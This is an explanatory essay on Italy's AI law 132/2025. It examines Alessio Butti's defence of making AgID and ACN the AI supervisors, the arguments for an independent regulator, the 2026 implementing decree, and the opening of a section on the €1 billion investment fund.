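# Alessio Butti's Defence of Italy's AI Law: the Choice of AgID and ACN as Regulators and the €1 Billion Fund

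## Butti, the bill and what the law decided

Law 132/2025, Italy's law on artificial intelligence (AI), came into force on 10 October 2025. It made Italy the first EU country with a comprehensive AI law of its own, in addition to the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that applies in every member state. Alessio Butti, the Italian government's undersecretary for innovation, represented the government on the bill in Parliament and defended it in the press. Two of the law's provisions are disputed. One gives the supervision of AI to two government agencies instead of an independent regulator, and the other authorises up to €1 billion of public investment in technology companies.

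Most of the law concerns matters other than the regulators and the fund. Its 28 articles set principles for the use of AI in health care, at work, in the professions, in public offices and in the courts. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. The law also makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to cause someone unjust harm by spreading deceptive AI-made images, videos or voices without that person's consent. Article 3 rules out new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, therefore describes the law as complementary provisions on matters that the Act delegates to member states. The choice of supervisors is one of those matters. Butti also called the law complementary when he spoke to the journalist Alessia Cruciani for *Intelligenza artificiale,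 sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo* (2025). He added that it extends to defence, security and criminal liability, which he said lie outside the Union's competence.

### Butti's office and his part in the bill

Butti belongs to Fratelli d'Italia, the party of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni. He is undersecretary of state at the Presidency of the Council of Ministers (the prime minister's office), responsible for technological innovation and the digital transition. An undersecretary ranks below a minister, exercises powers delegated by the prime minister, and may speak for the government in either house of parliament. The office's Department for Digital Transformation works in Butti's field, and the law gives it several tasks.

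Press captions differ on which house of Parliament Butti sits in. The Senato della Repubblica's official list, *Senators Previously Serving in the Chamber of Deputies*, shows that he is a senator in the legislature that began in October 2022 and previously sat in the Chamber.

The title page of the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) names Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, as the bill's presenters. Butti handled it in parliament. Committee minutes from the Senato della Repubblica (2024) list him as the government's representative on 20 November 2024, when senators began presenting their amendments, and the Camera dei deputati's *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari* (2025) lists him again on 16 April 2025, when the Chamber's committees took up the bill.

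Minutes of the Senato della Repubblica (2025) show that on the morning of 19 March 2025 Butti also proposed new wording for four amendments, and that the rapporteurs, the two senators in charge of the text, rewrote them accordingly. Two dealt with AI in the professions and in the courts, and the other two concerned the article that delegates further law-making to the government. One of the latter contained a clause allowing the government to depart from the usual statutory limits when it sets penalties. That clause is now in the law, so Butti worked on the passage that is the source of the supervisors' power to punish.

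In the final debate on 17 September, Andrea De Priamo, a senator from Butti's own party, thanked him for guiding the bill with attention to requests from Parliament, and not only from the majority. The Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025) of that sitting also records a complaint by Lorenzo Basso of the Democratic Party, the main opposition party, that the majority had rejected many of his party's amendments out of prejudice. De Priamo's thanks are good evidence that Butti led the process, but weaker evidence that it was open, because the two men belong to the same party.

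### From DDL 1146 to Law 132/2025

The government sent the bill, DDL 1146, to the Senate on 20 May 2024, one day before the EU gave its final approval to the AI Act. Two Senate committees examined it jointly for ten months. In November 2024, the European Commission sent Italy a detailed opinion, which is a formal objection, on the draft. The committees reported on 19 March 2025 and the full Senate passed the bill the next day.

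The Chamber of Deputies approved an amended version on 25 June 2025. *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), from the research office of the Democratic Party's deputies (Deputati PD), gives the count as 136 to 94, with 5 abstentions. Both houses of the Italian Parliament must approve the same text, so the amended bill went back to the Senate, which gave its final approval on 17 September 2025 by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions. The bill had taken just under sixteen months from presentation to final vote. The law is dated 23 September, appeared in the official gazette on 25 September and took effect on 10 October.

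The early debates use different article numbers from the final law. When the rapporteur Rosa explained the bill to senators on 19 March 2025, the two agencies were in Article 18 and the investment fund in Article 21 (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025). The committees had inserted two new articles, provisionally numbered 8-bis and 14-bis, earlier in the text. When the Senate renumbered the bill, the agencies moved to Article 20 and the fund to Article 23, where they have stayed.

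### What Article 70 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act binds companies directly, but the EU relies on national inspectors to enforce it for most AI systems. Article 70 therefore requires each member state to establish or designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority.

A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations, called notified bodies, that check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority oversees the systems themselves and can demand documents, carry out inspections, and order a company to correct a system or take it off the market. These powers are backed by fines, which can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for practices that the AI Act prohibits outright.

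The article also requires these bodies to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members to refrain from any action incompatible with their duties. A state that respects those principles may assign the tasks to one body or several, as suits its own administration. It must give them adequate money and equipment and enough permanent staff, whose expertise must cover AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. It must also name a market surveillance authority as the single point of contact for the rest of the EU.

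States had until 2 August 2025 to do this. The Senate had not yet held its final vote on DDL 1146 by then, and Italy's designations took legal effect about ten weeks late.

### Who does what under Article 20

Article 20 of the law, printed in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), names two "national authorities for artificial intelligence".

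The Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale (AgID), the government agency for digitalising public administration, becomes the notifying authority. It sets the procedures for approving the organisations that check AI systems, and then monitors those organisations. The Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale (ACN), the national cybersecurity agency, becomes the market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and handles inspections and penalties.

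Both agencies must promote AI as well as supervise it. AgID is responsible for encouraging innovation and development in general, and ACN for encouraging them in relation to cybersecurity. Together they run regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings where developers can test a system and bring it into line with the rules. They must consult the defence ministry on systems with both civilian and military uses, and the justice ministry on systems meant for the courts. Although the law makes ACN a supervisor of AI, Article 6 exempts the agency's own work to protect national security in cyberspace.

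In finance, the Bank of Italy, CONSOB (the stock market regulator) and IVASS (the insurance regulator) instead act as market surveillance authorities for the institutions they already oversee. The AI Act makes this the default for high-risk systems directly connected with financial services, such as software that decides whether a customer is creditworthy.

The government's original bill did not name any of the financial regulators in its article on authorities. The committees added them, as shown in the committee report, the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which prints the original and amended texts side by side. The original also gave AgID and ACN their tasks without citing Article 70, and the committees added the paragraph that assigns each agency its formal role under that article. The choice of the two agencies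 did not change between May 2024 and the final vote.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, the data protection authority, and AGCOM, the communications authority, keep their existing powers but receive no new role under Article 20. AGCOM also coordinates enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act in Italy. The bill included the Garante from the start, and according to Rosa's September account, the Chamber's amendments added AGCOM. When a company's AI system processes personal data, the Garante can still act against the company under data protection law, while ACN acts under the AI Act.

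Article 20 creates a committee at the prime minister's office to coordinate the agencies. Its members are the directors general of AgID and ACN and the head of the Department for Digital Transformation. Senior figures from the three financial regulators join when the agenda concerns their field. The Garante and AGCOM have no seat, although De Priamo described the body to the Senate as a committee of all the authorities that deal with AI. The law only obliges AgID and ACN, in general terms, to cooperate with independent authorities. In July 2024 the Senate's constitutional affairs committee had suggested spelling out how the coordination committee would operate and what principles would govern that cooperation, but the final text does neither.

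(Article 19 sets up a different committee, made up of ministers and chaired by the prime minister or a delegate. It steers publicly funded bodies and foundations working on digital innovation, and has no supervisory tasks.)

Article 20 names the supervisors but gives little detail about their powers. Article 24 gave the government twelve months to set these out in legislative decrees, after consulting the Garante and the parliamentary committees. The decrees must let the market surveillance authority demand information from providers, inspect premises without notice and check tests carried out in real conditions. The government sent the decree on the powers of AgID and ACN to Parliament in 2026. Article 27 forbids new costs to public finances, apart from a small foreign ministry project, and requires public bodies to manage with their existing staff and funds. That is hard to reconcile with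 the staffing that Article 70 requires, unless the agencies already had spare staff or later measures fund more.

### Agencies and independent authorities

The law calls AgID and ACN "national authorities", which can mislead because in Italian usage an *autorità indipendente* is a body outside the government's political direction. AgID and ACN are agencies, with their own legal identity and a good deal of autonomy in running their affairs, but they answer to the executive.

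The prime minister, or a minister whom the prime minister delegates, directs and supervises AgID and chooses its director general after a public selection. Under Legislative Decree 300 of 1999, the general statute on government agencies, a minister supervising an agency can issue directives that set objectives, and approves the agency's programmes, budgets and accounts.

ACN is closer still to the prime minister. Under Decree-Law 82 of 2021, which created the agency, the prime minister has overall direction of cybersecurity policy and can appoint and dismiss ACN's director general after the cabinet deliberates. Parliament sets ACN's annual funding in the budget law, based on needs the prime minister determines. Under Article 28 of Law 132/2025, ACN can sign cooperation agreements with private firms on its own, but it needs the prime minister's authorisation to join a consortium, foundation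 or company.

The Garante differs on each of these points. Parliament elects its four members, two from each house, for non-renewable seven-year terms, and the members choose one of themselves as president. No minister can give them instructions. The state also funds the Garante, but the Garante has a separate budget that it manages itself.

For a regulator's independence, the powers to direct and dismiss matter more than the power to appoint. The government proposes the members of CONSOB, but Italian law treats CONSOB as independent because its members serve a fixed term and take no orders from ministers. The prime minister has the power both to direct and to dismiss at ACN.

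European law is far more explicit about the independence of data protection authorities than of AI authorities. The General Data Protection Regulation requires "complete independence" of bodies like the Garante, forbids them to seek or take instructions from anybody, and regulates how their members leave office. Article 70 of the AI Act requires authorities to act independently but sets no rules on appointment, dismissal or ministerial directives. A government agency can comply if "independently" refers only to how an authority handles its cases. If the word also covers the authority's position in relation to ministers, ACN is harder to defend than AgID.

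## The government's case for AgID and ACN

Butti announced the choice of AgID and ACN before the government had presented a bill. In the spring of 2024 he told the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that the two agencies would supervise AI, according to the legal newsletter Legge Zero, in *IA* (2024). He repeated this in April at a conference held by the publisher Class Editori, whose newspaper quoted him as ruling out a dedicated regulator. He said that Italy perhaps needed to promote AI more than regulate it at that stage, and that the agencies offered specialised skills.

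That remark helps to explain why the law gives its supervisors the job of promoting AI as well as policing it. There was some reason to worry about slow adoption, since a Microsoft manager told the same conference that half of Italian businesses reported never having used AI to automate a process. A supervisor that already works with such businesses might help them comply instead of frightening them off. But the AI Act creates a supervisory job, and ACN's deputy director, Nunzia Ciardi, described her agency's likely role that day as checking products on the market. Butti did not say whether promotion or control should prevail when the two conflict.

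Butti gave his fullest defence on 10 October 2025, the day the law took effect, in *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, an interview for the newspaper Il Giornale. Astorri asked him why the government had picked these two agencies rather than another body. Butti called it a "political choice" to appoint two agencies within the Presidency of the Council that have specific skills. He said AgID already works on bringing AI into public administration, and ACN on cybersecurity. Both would continue their current work and strengthen their work on AI, he said, while other authorities, such as AGCOM, would keep their powers.

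"Political choice" is a fair description of the selection of AgID and ACN, since the AI Act leaves that decision to each state. The choice therefore has to be justified by the reasons Butti gave, which do not include independence. He mentioned the agencies' place inside the prime minister's office as if it were a point in their favour, although critics object to it more than to anything else.

### Expertise

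Butti's best argument is expertise. CINI, a consortium of Italian university computer science departments, recorded a meeting on the subject in *AI Act quali prospettive per l'Italia*. At the meeting, an AgID representative named Pucciarelli said the agency had included AI in its three-year plan for public-sector computing. It had also published ten recommendations for public offices that use AI or want to try it.

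The agencies' other work supports Butti's case better than the examples he chose. AgID is Italy's supervisory body for electronic signatures and similar trust services under EU law, so it already vets and monitors private providers, which is close to what a notifying authority does. ACN enforces the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity in Italy and can inspect and fine companies. A new authority would have to develop these capabilities from scratch.

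The agencies' expertise still only partly fits the role. Advising a ministry on how to use AI is different from judging whether a laboratory is competent to test it. ACN specialises in whether systems can resist attack, but a secure system can still treat people unfairly. In March 2025, Susanna Camusso of the Democratic Party gave the Senate the example of recruitment software that automatically discards women who apply for an engineering job. Spotting that takes knowledge of discrimination law and statistics, and Article 70 calls for an authority's staff to understand fundamental rights as well as cybersecurity. Legge Zero had already listed the need for technical, ethical, legal and economic skills among the problems to be solved whichever authority was chosen.

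Even if AgID and ACN had exactly the right skills, they might not be independent, since an agency can know a great deal about AI and still take directions from the prime minister.

### Continuity and certainty

Some critics called the law generic because it left the real rules to later decrees. Butti rejected this criticism when he spoke to Alfieri in *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali* (Avvenire, 18 September 2025). He pointed to the €1 billion for investment and the choice of AgID and ACN, two agencies that were already active and would keep their functions.

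Using working agencies has a practical advantage that Butti could have pressed harder. Italy was already late in naming its authorities. A new regulator would have needed a statute, a board, offices and staff before it could open its first file, and Italy would have been later still. (Not everyone in the majority seems to have noticed that the bill avoided this. Elena Murelli of the Lega, a party in the governing coalition, praised it in the Senate for creating a national AI authority.)

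Continuity is a reason not to create a new authority, but it cannot explain why the government preferred AgID and ACN to the Garante and AGCOM. Both were also operating in 2025, and the Garante had asked in the spring of 2024 for a role in enforcing the AI Act.

Naming the agencies only partly answers the charge of vagueness that Butti was addressing. It settled who would supervise, but how they would inspect, what procedure they would follow and how they would set penalties still depended on later decrees. The critics were complaining about those decrees, so they were largely right on this point.

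The same gap affects the defence he gave to Panorama magazine on 1 October. According to Da Rold, in *Butti*, he said that the law gave companies "certain rules, predictable timescales, defined responsibilities". He said he was amused by critics who saw only red tape, and argued that clear limits would shorten the path from prototype to market for small companies. Companies could learn from Article 20 which office to write to, but they could not yet learn from the law how long an investigation would last or what a given breach would cost. Any clearly designated regulator, including an independent one, could also provide certainty.

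### The other regulators keep their powers

Butti's last argument is that the agencies take no powers away from other authorities. In *I vantaggi dell'"AI Act" «Meno costi, dati sicuri e imprese competitive»*, a September 2025 interview with Roncoroni for a local newspaper in his home area of Como, he said that who steps in when someone abuses AI depends on the violation. ACN handles system security and breaches of technical obligations. The competent authorities, starting with the Garante, handle personal data, transparency and discrimination, along with the regulators of particular sectors. Crimes go to the police and the courts.

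This division of labour is reassuring, but it gives the Garante more than Article 20 does. The AI Act has its own transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and it requires the makers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias. Outside finance, Article 20 makes ACN the market surveillance authority for these rules too, while the Garante has to rely on data protection law. The AI Act does let public bodies that protect fundamental rights demand documents about high-risk systems, but it does not let them order a system off the market on that basis.

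The legal basis for Butti's assurance is the clause in Article 20 that preserves the powers of the Garante and AGCOM. The clause already covered the Garante when the bill reached the Chamber, so the government conceded little by letting deputies add AGCOM. According to Rosa, the addition refers to AGCOM's existing role as coordinator of digital services, which concerns online platforms and other intermediaries.

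Without the clause, a company could argue that the new law, being later and more specific, had removed AI from the jurisdiction of the Garante or AGCOM. But both authorities draw the powers in question from EU regulations, which an Italian statute cannot override, so the clause mostly confirms what Italy would have had to respect anyway.

The government gave up little. In March, the Senate had rejected an amendment by Aurora Floridia, a senator in the group for the autonomous regions, under which the two agencies would have worked in liaison with the Garante, AGCOM and the competition authority, each mentioned by name. The law instead keeps a general duty to cooperate with independent authorities. It names AGCOM to preserve its existing powers, not to make it a partner in applying the AI Act.

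### Spain and other member states

Butti told Astorri that Spain had made a similar choice, except that it had created an agency for the purpose. He was referring to AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. The Spanish government approved its statute by royal decree in August 2023, a year before the AI Act came into force.

The comparison with Spain helps Butti on legal status. AESIA is a state agency attached to the ministry in charge of digital transformation, and the secretary of state responsible for digitalisation and AI presides over it. It is not one of Spain's independent administrative authorities, a separate legal category that includes the data protection agency. Italy is not alone, then, in giving a body close to the government responsibility for the AI Act, though Spain's example does not prove that either arrangement satisfies Article 70.

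The Spanish example helps Butti less on nearly every other point. Spain created AESIA, a new body that deals only with AI, which is the kind of body Butti had said Italy did not need. Anyone who finds the Spanish model attractive has a reason to doubt his argument from continuity. AESIA also has no national security mission, whereas ACN exists to protect the state's networks and will supervise AI alongside that work.

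Spain has also planned to divide supervision among several bodies. Under a draft law that its government approved in March 2025, the data protection agency would oversee biometric and border systems, the governing council of the judiciary would oversee AI in the courts, and the central electoral board would oversee systems that affect democratic processes. AESIA would supervise most other systems. Article 20 of Italy's law assigns finance to independent regulators but makes no similar provision for borders, courts or elections.

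Other countries' plans show that several kinds of regulator were possible. In the spring of 2024, before the AI Act was final, Legge Zero reported that the Netherlands had picked its privacy authority and Austria its telecommunications regulator. Denmark, whose national law has been in force since August 2025, may be the closest parallel to Italy. Its lead authority is the government's own Agency for Digital Government, which resembles AgID, but the law also makes the data protection authority and the courts' administration market surveillance authorities. In Germany, the digital ministry published a draft law in September 2025 that would give the role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, and create an independent chamber inside it for the most sensitive systems.

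So Butti can fairly say that giving a government agency the leading role is an accepted option in Europe. Spain, Denmark and Germany also support the point, which he did not make, that a government can choose such an agency and still reserve the uses that most affect people's rights for a body with stronger guarantees.

### What Butti said in Parliament

Butti gave these reasons to journalists but said much less in the Senate. The Senate's record of 19 and 20 March 2025 shows that the question of independence came up there. Antonio Nicita of the Democratic Party said his group had asked for an independent authority instead of an agency, so that the regulator would not be an expression of "the government of today or tomorrow". He said the government had not been persuaded.

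De Priamo, the senator from Butti's party, answered him. He argued that the choice was consistent with the AI Act and would allow better coordination in applying European rules. He said it would also make it easier to carry out the national AI strategy, which he believed could be done only in coordination with the government. He added that the agencies were "by definition and by law" free and independent in their activities.

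De Priamo has a point about the strategy. The prime minister's Department for Digital Transformation drafts it in agreement with AgID and ACN, and agreement should be easier when both agencies answer to the same office. It is harder to see why an inspector deciding whether a company has broken the law needs to coordinate with the government, and such coordination is dangerous when the system under inspection belongs to a ministry. His claim about independence holds for the agencies' day-to-day autonomy, but it leaves out the prime minister's powers over them.

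The next morning neither the rapporteurs nor Butti used their right to reply to the debate. When the Senate reached the article on the authorities, Rosa opposed every amendment and Butti said the government agreed with him. None of the amendments put to the vote that day would have replaced the two agencies. Besides Floridia's, they included amendments to seat two representatives of the regions and local authorities on the coordination committee and to have the agencies promote digital literacy and retrain unemployed people. The Senate rejected them all and approved the article. Basso, whose party had used up its speaking time, got one minute to speak. He objected that senators had not properly discussed who would enforce the AI Act and predicted they would regret it.

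Stefano Patuanelli of the Five Star Movement, another opposition party, complained in the same sitting that when senators in committee asked the government why it opposed their amendments, it answered that it was against them because it was against them. This is an opponent's account and concerns a different article, on where public bodies keep their data, but Butti's one-line opinion on the authorities does not contradict it.

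He spoke at more length on 16 July 2025, when the bill was back before the Senate committees. According to the Senato della Repubblica's summary, he said that the government had been as open as possible to all parties in Parliament, and he described the bill as a starting point for later measures on AI and innovation, including some on work and welfare. The summary includes no remarks by him on AgID or ACN, but the senators who spoke before him had not raised the subject either. They had complained about data servers, skills and energy, and about the majority's habit of refusing changes in the Senate and then accepting them in the Chamber.

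Calling the bill a starting point was reasonable, since it delegated so much to the government, but it is somewhat inconsistent with Butti's denial to Avvenire two months later that the law was generic. On 17 September, before the final vote, Butti again waived his reply, so De Priamo's speech in March remained the government side's main answer to the senators who had asked for an independent authority.

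## The case for an independent regulator

The civil society groups Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes set out the full argument for an independent authority in *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025). They belong to the Network for Digital Human Rights, a coalition that also includes Amnesty International Italia.

Supporters of an independent regulator argue that having AgID and ACN supervise AI breaches the AI Act. They say Article 70 requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently, but both agencies carry out government policy and the government chooses their heads.

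### What "independently" requires

The Network takes "independently" to mean that the government neither directs an authority politically nor influences who runs it. This is close to the Italian idea of an independent authority, and the Network offers the Garante and AGCM, the competition authority, as models. But an EU regulation has to mean the same thing in every member state, so Italian usage cannot determine what the word means.

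Article 74(8) of the Act also counts against the Network's reading. For high-risk AI used in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes, it requires states to appoint either a data protection authority or another body that meets the independence conditions of Directive 2016/680, the EU law on data protection in policing and criminal justice. This rule would be largely pointless if Article 70 already required that much independence of every AI authority. Cappai (2025), in a chapter on the AI Act and data protection law, also treats Article 70 as leaving states some discretion.

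Italy would still breach Article 70 if a minister told ACN to drop a case against a favoured company and ACN obeyed, whatever the agency's legal status. ACN is more exposed to that kind of pressure than the Garante, so the Network has good reason to worry. But that risk is harder to call a breach before anyone has interfered.

The Network is mostly right about the agencies, since the prime minister's office directs both. But the Network puts too much weight on appointments, because Directive 2016/680 lets a government appoint the members of a data protection authority, as the Network acknowledges. However, the Directive forbids those members to seek or accept instructions from anyone, and an agency under the prime minister's direction cannot meet that condition.

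### The Commission's detailed opinion

The Network relies mainly on the European Commission's detailed opinion on the bill, C(2024) 7814. The Network dates the opinion to 5 November 2024, while two legal commentaries, Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, and Agrati (2025), give 4 November. The Commission issued it under Directive 2015/1535, which requires states to notify the Commission of draft technical rules and delay adopting them while it examines them.

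Burelli, relying on a record of the Chamber of Deputies, finds that the opinion concerned two provisions. Under one, public bodies were to favour AI suppliers that keep critical data in Italian data centres. The other required broadcasters and platforms to label AI-made content, which Burelli thinks went beyond the AI Act's transparency rules. Agrati lists the same provisions and adds that the Commission warned of infringement proceedings, the procedure by which it can take a state to the EU's Court of Justice. Neither commentary mentions the article on AgID and ACN.

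The Network, which learned of the opinion from the papers of the Senate's EU policies committee, reports that the Commission also reminded Italy that its AI authorities must have the level of independence set by Directive 2016/680. Besides the ban on instructions, the Directive requires a transparent appointment procedure, staff who answer only to the authority's members, and a separate public budget large enough to protect its independence. These accounts are probably compatible, because the choice of a supervisor is not a technical rule and the Commission could comment on it without including it in its formal objections.

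The AI Act does not support the Network's view that the reminder applies to all AI supervision. The Act brings in the Directive's independence conditions through Article 74(8), whose scope the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2024) quoted in a March 2024 document. The article covers biometric systems used by police, border authorities, courts or bodies involved in democratic processes, as well as the other high-risk systems that the Act lists for policing, migration, justice and democratic processes. It does not cover recruitment software, exam-marking systems or AI in machinery. A Commission opinion cannot widen a regulation, so the strict standard applies only to the systems in Article 74(8).

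Within those limits the objection was correct, because Article 20 put ACN in charge of police facial recognition, and ACN does not meet the Directive's conditions.

Italy responded more readily to the formal objections. The final law has no article on labelling AI content. It keeps the preference for Italian data centres, but now refers to "strategic" instead of "critical" data. Parliament left AgID and ACN in place and gave the Garante no role under Article 74(8). The government proposed giving the Garante that role only in June 2026, about nineteen months after the opinion.

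### Rival candidates

The critics agreed that the government had chosen badly, but they disagreed about who should replace the two agencies.

The Network proposed a new independent body as the notifying authority and AGCM as the market surveillance authority. It had earlier argued for a single new body with a board representing different interests in society. It said existing regulators would each see AI only from their own field, and nobody would be clearly accountable. Adding AGCM weakens that argument because it divides the work between two bodies, as the government did. AGCM would be more independent than ACN. But it deals with competition and consumer protection, whereas market surveillance under the AI Act means checking whether products meet detailed requirements, so its expertise, like ACN's, would fit the role only partly.

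Three Democratic Party senators, Basso, Nicita and Sensi, took up the Network's ideas in Senate bill 1245, which would have created a national authority for AI and neurotechnologies. According to the Network, the bill's procedure for appointing the authority's leaders would limit the executive's influence, and the authority would control its own organisation, administration and accounts. The neurotechnologies include brain-computer interfaces, which let people operate devices by thought. *Autorità nazionale per l'IA e le neurotecnologie* (2024), from the Partito Democratico, presents them as a promising aid for people with disabilities and a fast-changing field.

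This bill addresses the concern about independence more directly than the other alternatives. It would also have taken the longest to implement, because the authority would have had to recruit experts in two fields instead of one.

The Garante wanted to be the general market surveillance authority. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, made the case again before two Chamber committees in July 2026. In *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, he argued that giving the Garante this role would have simplified the system and reduced administrative burdens. He also argued that data protection authorities already have long experience with automated decisions based on personal data, which he described as the core of AI.

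This argument has some merit, because a company that sells facial recognition to both the police and shopping centres could deal with one supervisor. But much of the AI Act is about product safety, including AI in machinery and medical devices, where the Garante has no special expertise. Stanzione was also asking for powers for his own institution, and he told the same committees that it was badly short of staff.

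### Promoting AI and checking it

AgID's two roles may conflict, because the agency encourages public offices to use AI and also approves the organisations that certify systems those offices might buy. If it approves few certifiers, certification will be slow, and so will the adoption that AgID is supposed to promote, which could tempt the agency to approve weak certifiers.

This conflict is limited because ACN, not AgID, inspects the systems that public offices use. The AI Act also requires notifying authorities to avoid conflicts of interest with the organisations they approve. Staff who assess an application cannot also decide on it, and the authority may not sell consultancy services. AgID's guidance to public offices is free, so it does not break the consultancy rule, but the people who write it should probably not also assess laboratories.

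ACN's position is more troubling. Teresa Numerico, who teaches philosophy of technology at Roma Tre University, raised it before the Chamber's transport committee on 21 July 2026. She said that agencies that depend on the executive will have to check public administrations and the executive itself, and called this a dangerous "short circuit" between the controllers and the controlled (Numerico, 2026, *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421*).

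One example is software that a public body uses to decide who receives a social benefit. The AI Act treats it as high-risk, but it falls outside both Article 74(8) and the powers of the financial regulators. ACN would therefore have to investigate it, even if it were a flagship government project. ACN's director general would need some courage to order such a system withdrawn, though nothing in Article 70 clearly forbids this arrangement.

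### The implementing decree

On 10 June 2026, the cabinet gave preliminary approval to the decree on the agencies' powers. The government sent it to Parliament on 3 July as Government Act 421 and asked the committees to treat it as urgent, although the opinions of the Garante, AgID and ACN had not yet arrived.

The draft has 51 articles, and an explanatory report describes them one by one in the Governo italiano's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). On independence, the most important change is in Article 5. It makes the Garante the market surveillance authority for the systems covered by Article 74(8), which repairs the clearest defect in Law 132/2025. ACN remains the general authority. The Bank of Italy covers software that judges creditworthiness, and IVASS covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. (CONSOB is also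 on the list, but none of the high-risk categories now in the AI Act seems to fall to it.)

The explanatory report describes no new guarantee of independence for everything that stays with ACN. The government could have added a clause forbidding ministers to give instructions on individual cases, which would have addressed much of the criticism without creating a new authority.

The draft gives the prime minister's office a larger role. A prime ministerial decree, proposed by ACN, will determine how the agency carries out inspections and orders corrective measures. The financial regulators, by contrast, can write their own rules for supervising AI. The coordination committee at the prime minister's office may give AgID and ACN common guidance on their guidelines and cooperation agreements. It also sets the order in which companies enter the regulatory sandbox. These general powers do not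 let the prime minister decide individual cases, but they give the government influence over how ACN will work.

ACN can open a case after a serious incident, a complaint that is not plainly unfounded, a report from another authority or a check of its own. The law already called for unannounced inspections, and ACN can also carry them out remotely.

Instead of fining a company for a minor violation, an authority can order it to stop or can publish a statement naming it. If the company ignores the order, the fine for the original violation rises by up to a third, within the legal maximum. Individuals pay half of what companies would, and the AI Act's lower ceilings apply to small businesses and start-ups. This provides some of the certainty that Butti promised in 2025. Companies still have to wait for the rules on ACN's inspections, AgID's procedure for fines and the handling of complaints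 to ACN, which the draft leaves to later acts.

### Money and staff

Article 51 of the draft requires public bodies to do the new work with the people, equipment and money they already have. The government had little choice, since Article 27 of the law rules out new costs. But its explanatory report admits that AgID suffers from "persistent" staff shortages. AgID therefore lacks spare capacity, which makes the no-cost rule harder to reconcile with Article 70's requirement for adequate staff.

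The government's answer is to let the agencies keep the money from fines. ACN's fines return to its budget through the economy ministry, with priority for supervising AI, and AgID receives the full amount of its own. ACN already keeps the fines it imposes under cybersecurity law. But fines are a weak way to fund a regulator at the start, because an agency needs inspectors before it can find violations. AgID is also likely to collect little, since its fines mainly concern the organisations that certify AI systems, and there may never be many of those. AgID can charge these organisations for the cost of monitoring them and get help from the national accreditation body, which should relieve some of the pressure.

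Another drawback of depending on fines is that companies may suspect an agency of punishing them to pay its staff. Regular funding would avoid this and help the agencies plan.

Stanzione told the deputies that the lack of new money could significantly weaken the whole system of supervision. He described a "dramatic" and growing gap between the Garante's small staff and its duties, and said the authority had few people even compared with its counterparts in other member states. Numerico said that doing all this at practically zero cost guaranteed failure. Both criticised the government's design, but the government itself described the shortage at AgID, so the two sides partly agree about resources.

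### Reactions to the draft

In *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), adopted on 14 July, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali found the draft decree broadly consistent with the AI Act and supported it on four conditions. These included the power to issue guidelines in its own field, a reference to its existing procedure for fines, and a place in sandbox projects that use personal data. The draft had left the Garante out of the sandbox, which the Garante said was contrary to the AI Act.

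The Garante's remaining condition was that the government clarify who would be liable for mistakes in its new role. For some biometric systems used by police and migration authorities, the AI Act requires the market surveillance authority to carry out the certification as well. The Garante would therefore both certify these systems before use and supervise them afterwards, a conflict of roles that its independence from ministers would not remove.

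The Garante's opinion counts against the view that appointing AgID and ACN plainly breaches the AI Act. The Garante had wanted the general role and had every reason to point out a breach, yet it did not object to the two agencies. However, the opinion is not a ruling in their favour, because the Garante's task was to examine the effects on personal data, and it commented mostly on its own powers.

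Numerico did raise the objection, and added that the system was too complicated. She would have preferred one autonomous agency for all AI work, with other authorities only consulted. She was wrong to suggest that the AI Act calls for a single agency, and she exaggerated the overlap between AgID's work and ACN's.

Her complaint about complexity applies more strongly to the rest of the draft. A police force would answer to the Garante for high-risk facial recognition, but to ACN, working with the Garante, for AI tools that are not high-risk. When AI is part of a product such as a machine, ACN must work jointly with the authority for that product. If they disagree about who is responsible, the enterprise ministry convenes a meeting to help settle it. Some of this complexity comes from the AI Act and would burden an independent authority too, but each extra agreement between authorities takes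 staff time that the agencies lack.

### Where the decree stands

The government had until October 2026 to adopt the decree. No final version appears to be public as of early December, so it is unclear whether the government met the deadline or accepted the Garante's conditions. Without a decree in force, Article 20 still makes ACN responsible for the policing and migration systems that the AI Act reserves for a more independent body.

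The Commission does not appear to have opened infringement proceedings over the choice of AgID and ACN. When Alfredo Mantovano, another undersecretary in the prime minister's office, presented the draft, he said it came from constant dialogue with the EU (Briotti, 2026, *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*). That may help explain the Commission's restraint, but it is the government's own account. The Commission can still act, and would have a much easier case over the systems in Article 74(8) than over the rest of ACN's work.

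## The €1 billion fund and whether it is enough

Article 23 of Law 132/2025 authorises investment of up to €1 billion in technology companies through several venture capital funds, though these are usually referred to as a single €1 billion fund. CDP Venture Capital, the venture capital arm of the state investment bank Cassa Depositi e Prestiti (CDP), runs the funds. Venture capital funds buy stakes in young, risky companies in the hope that a few will grow enough to cover the losses on those that fail.

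### How the money reaches companies

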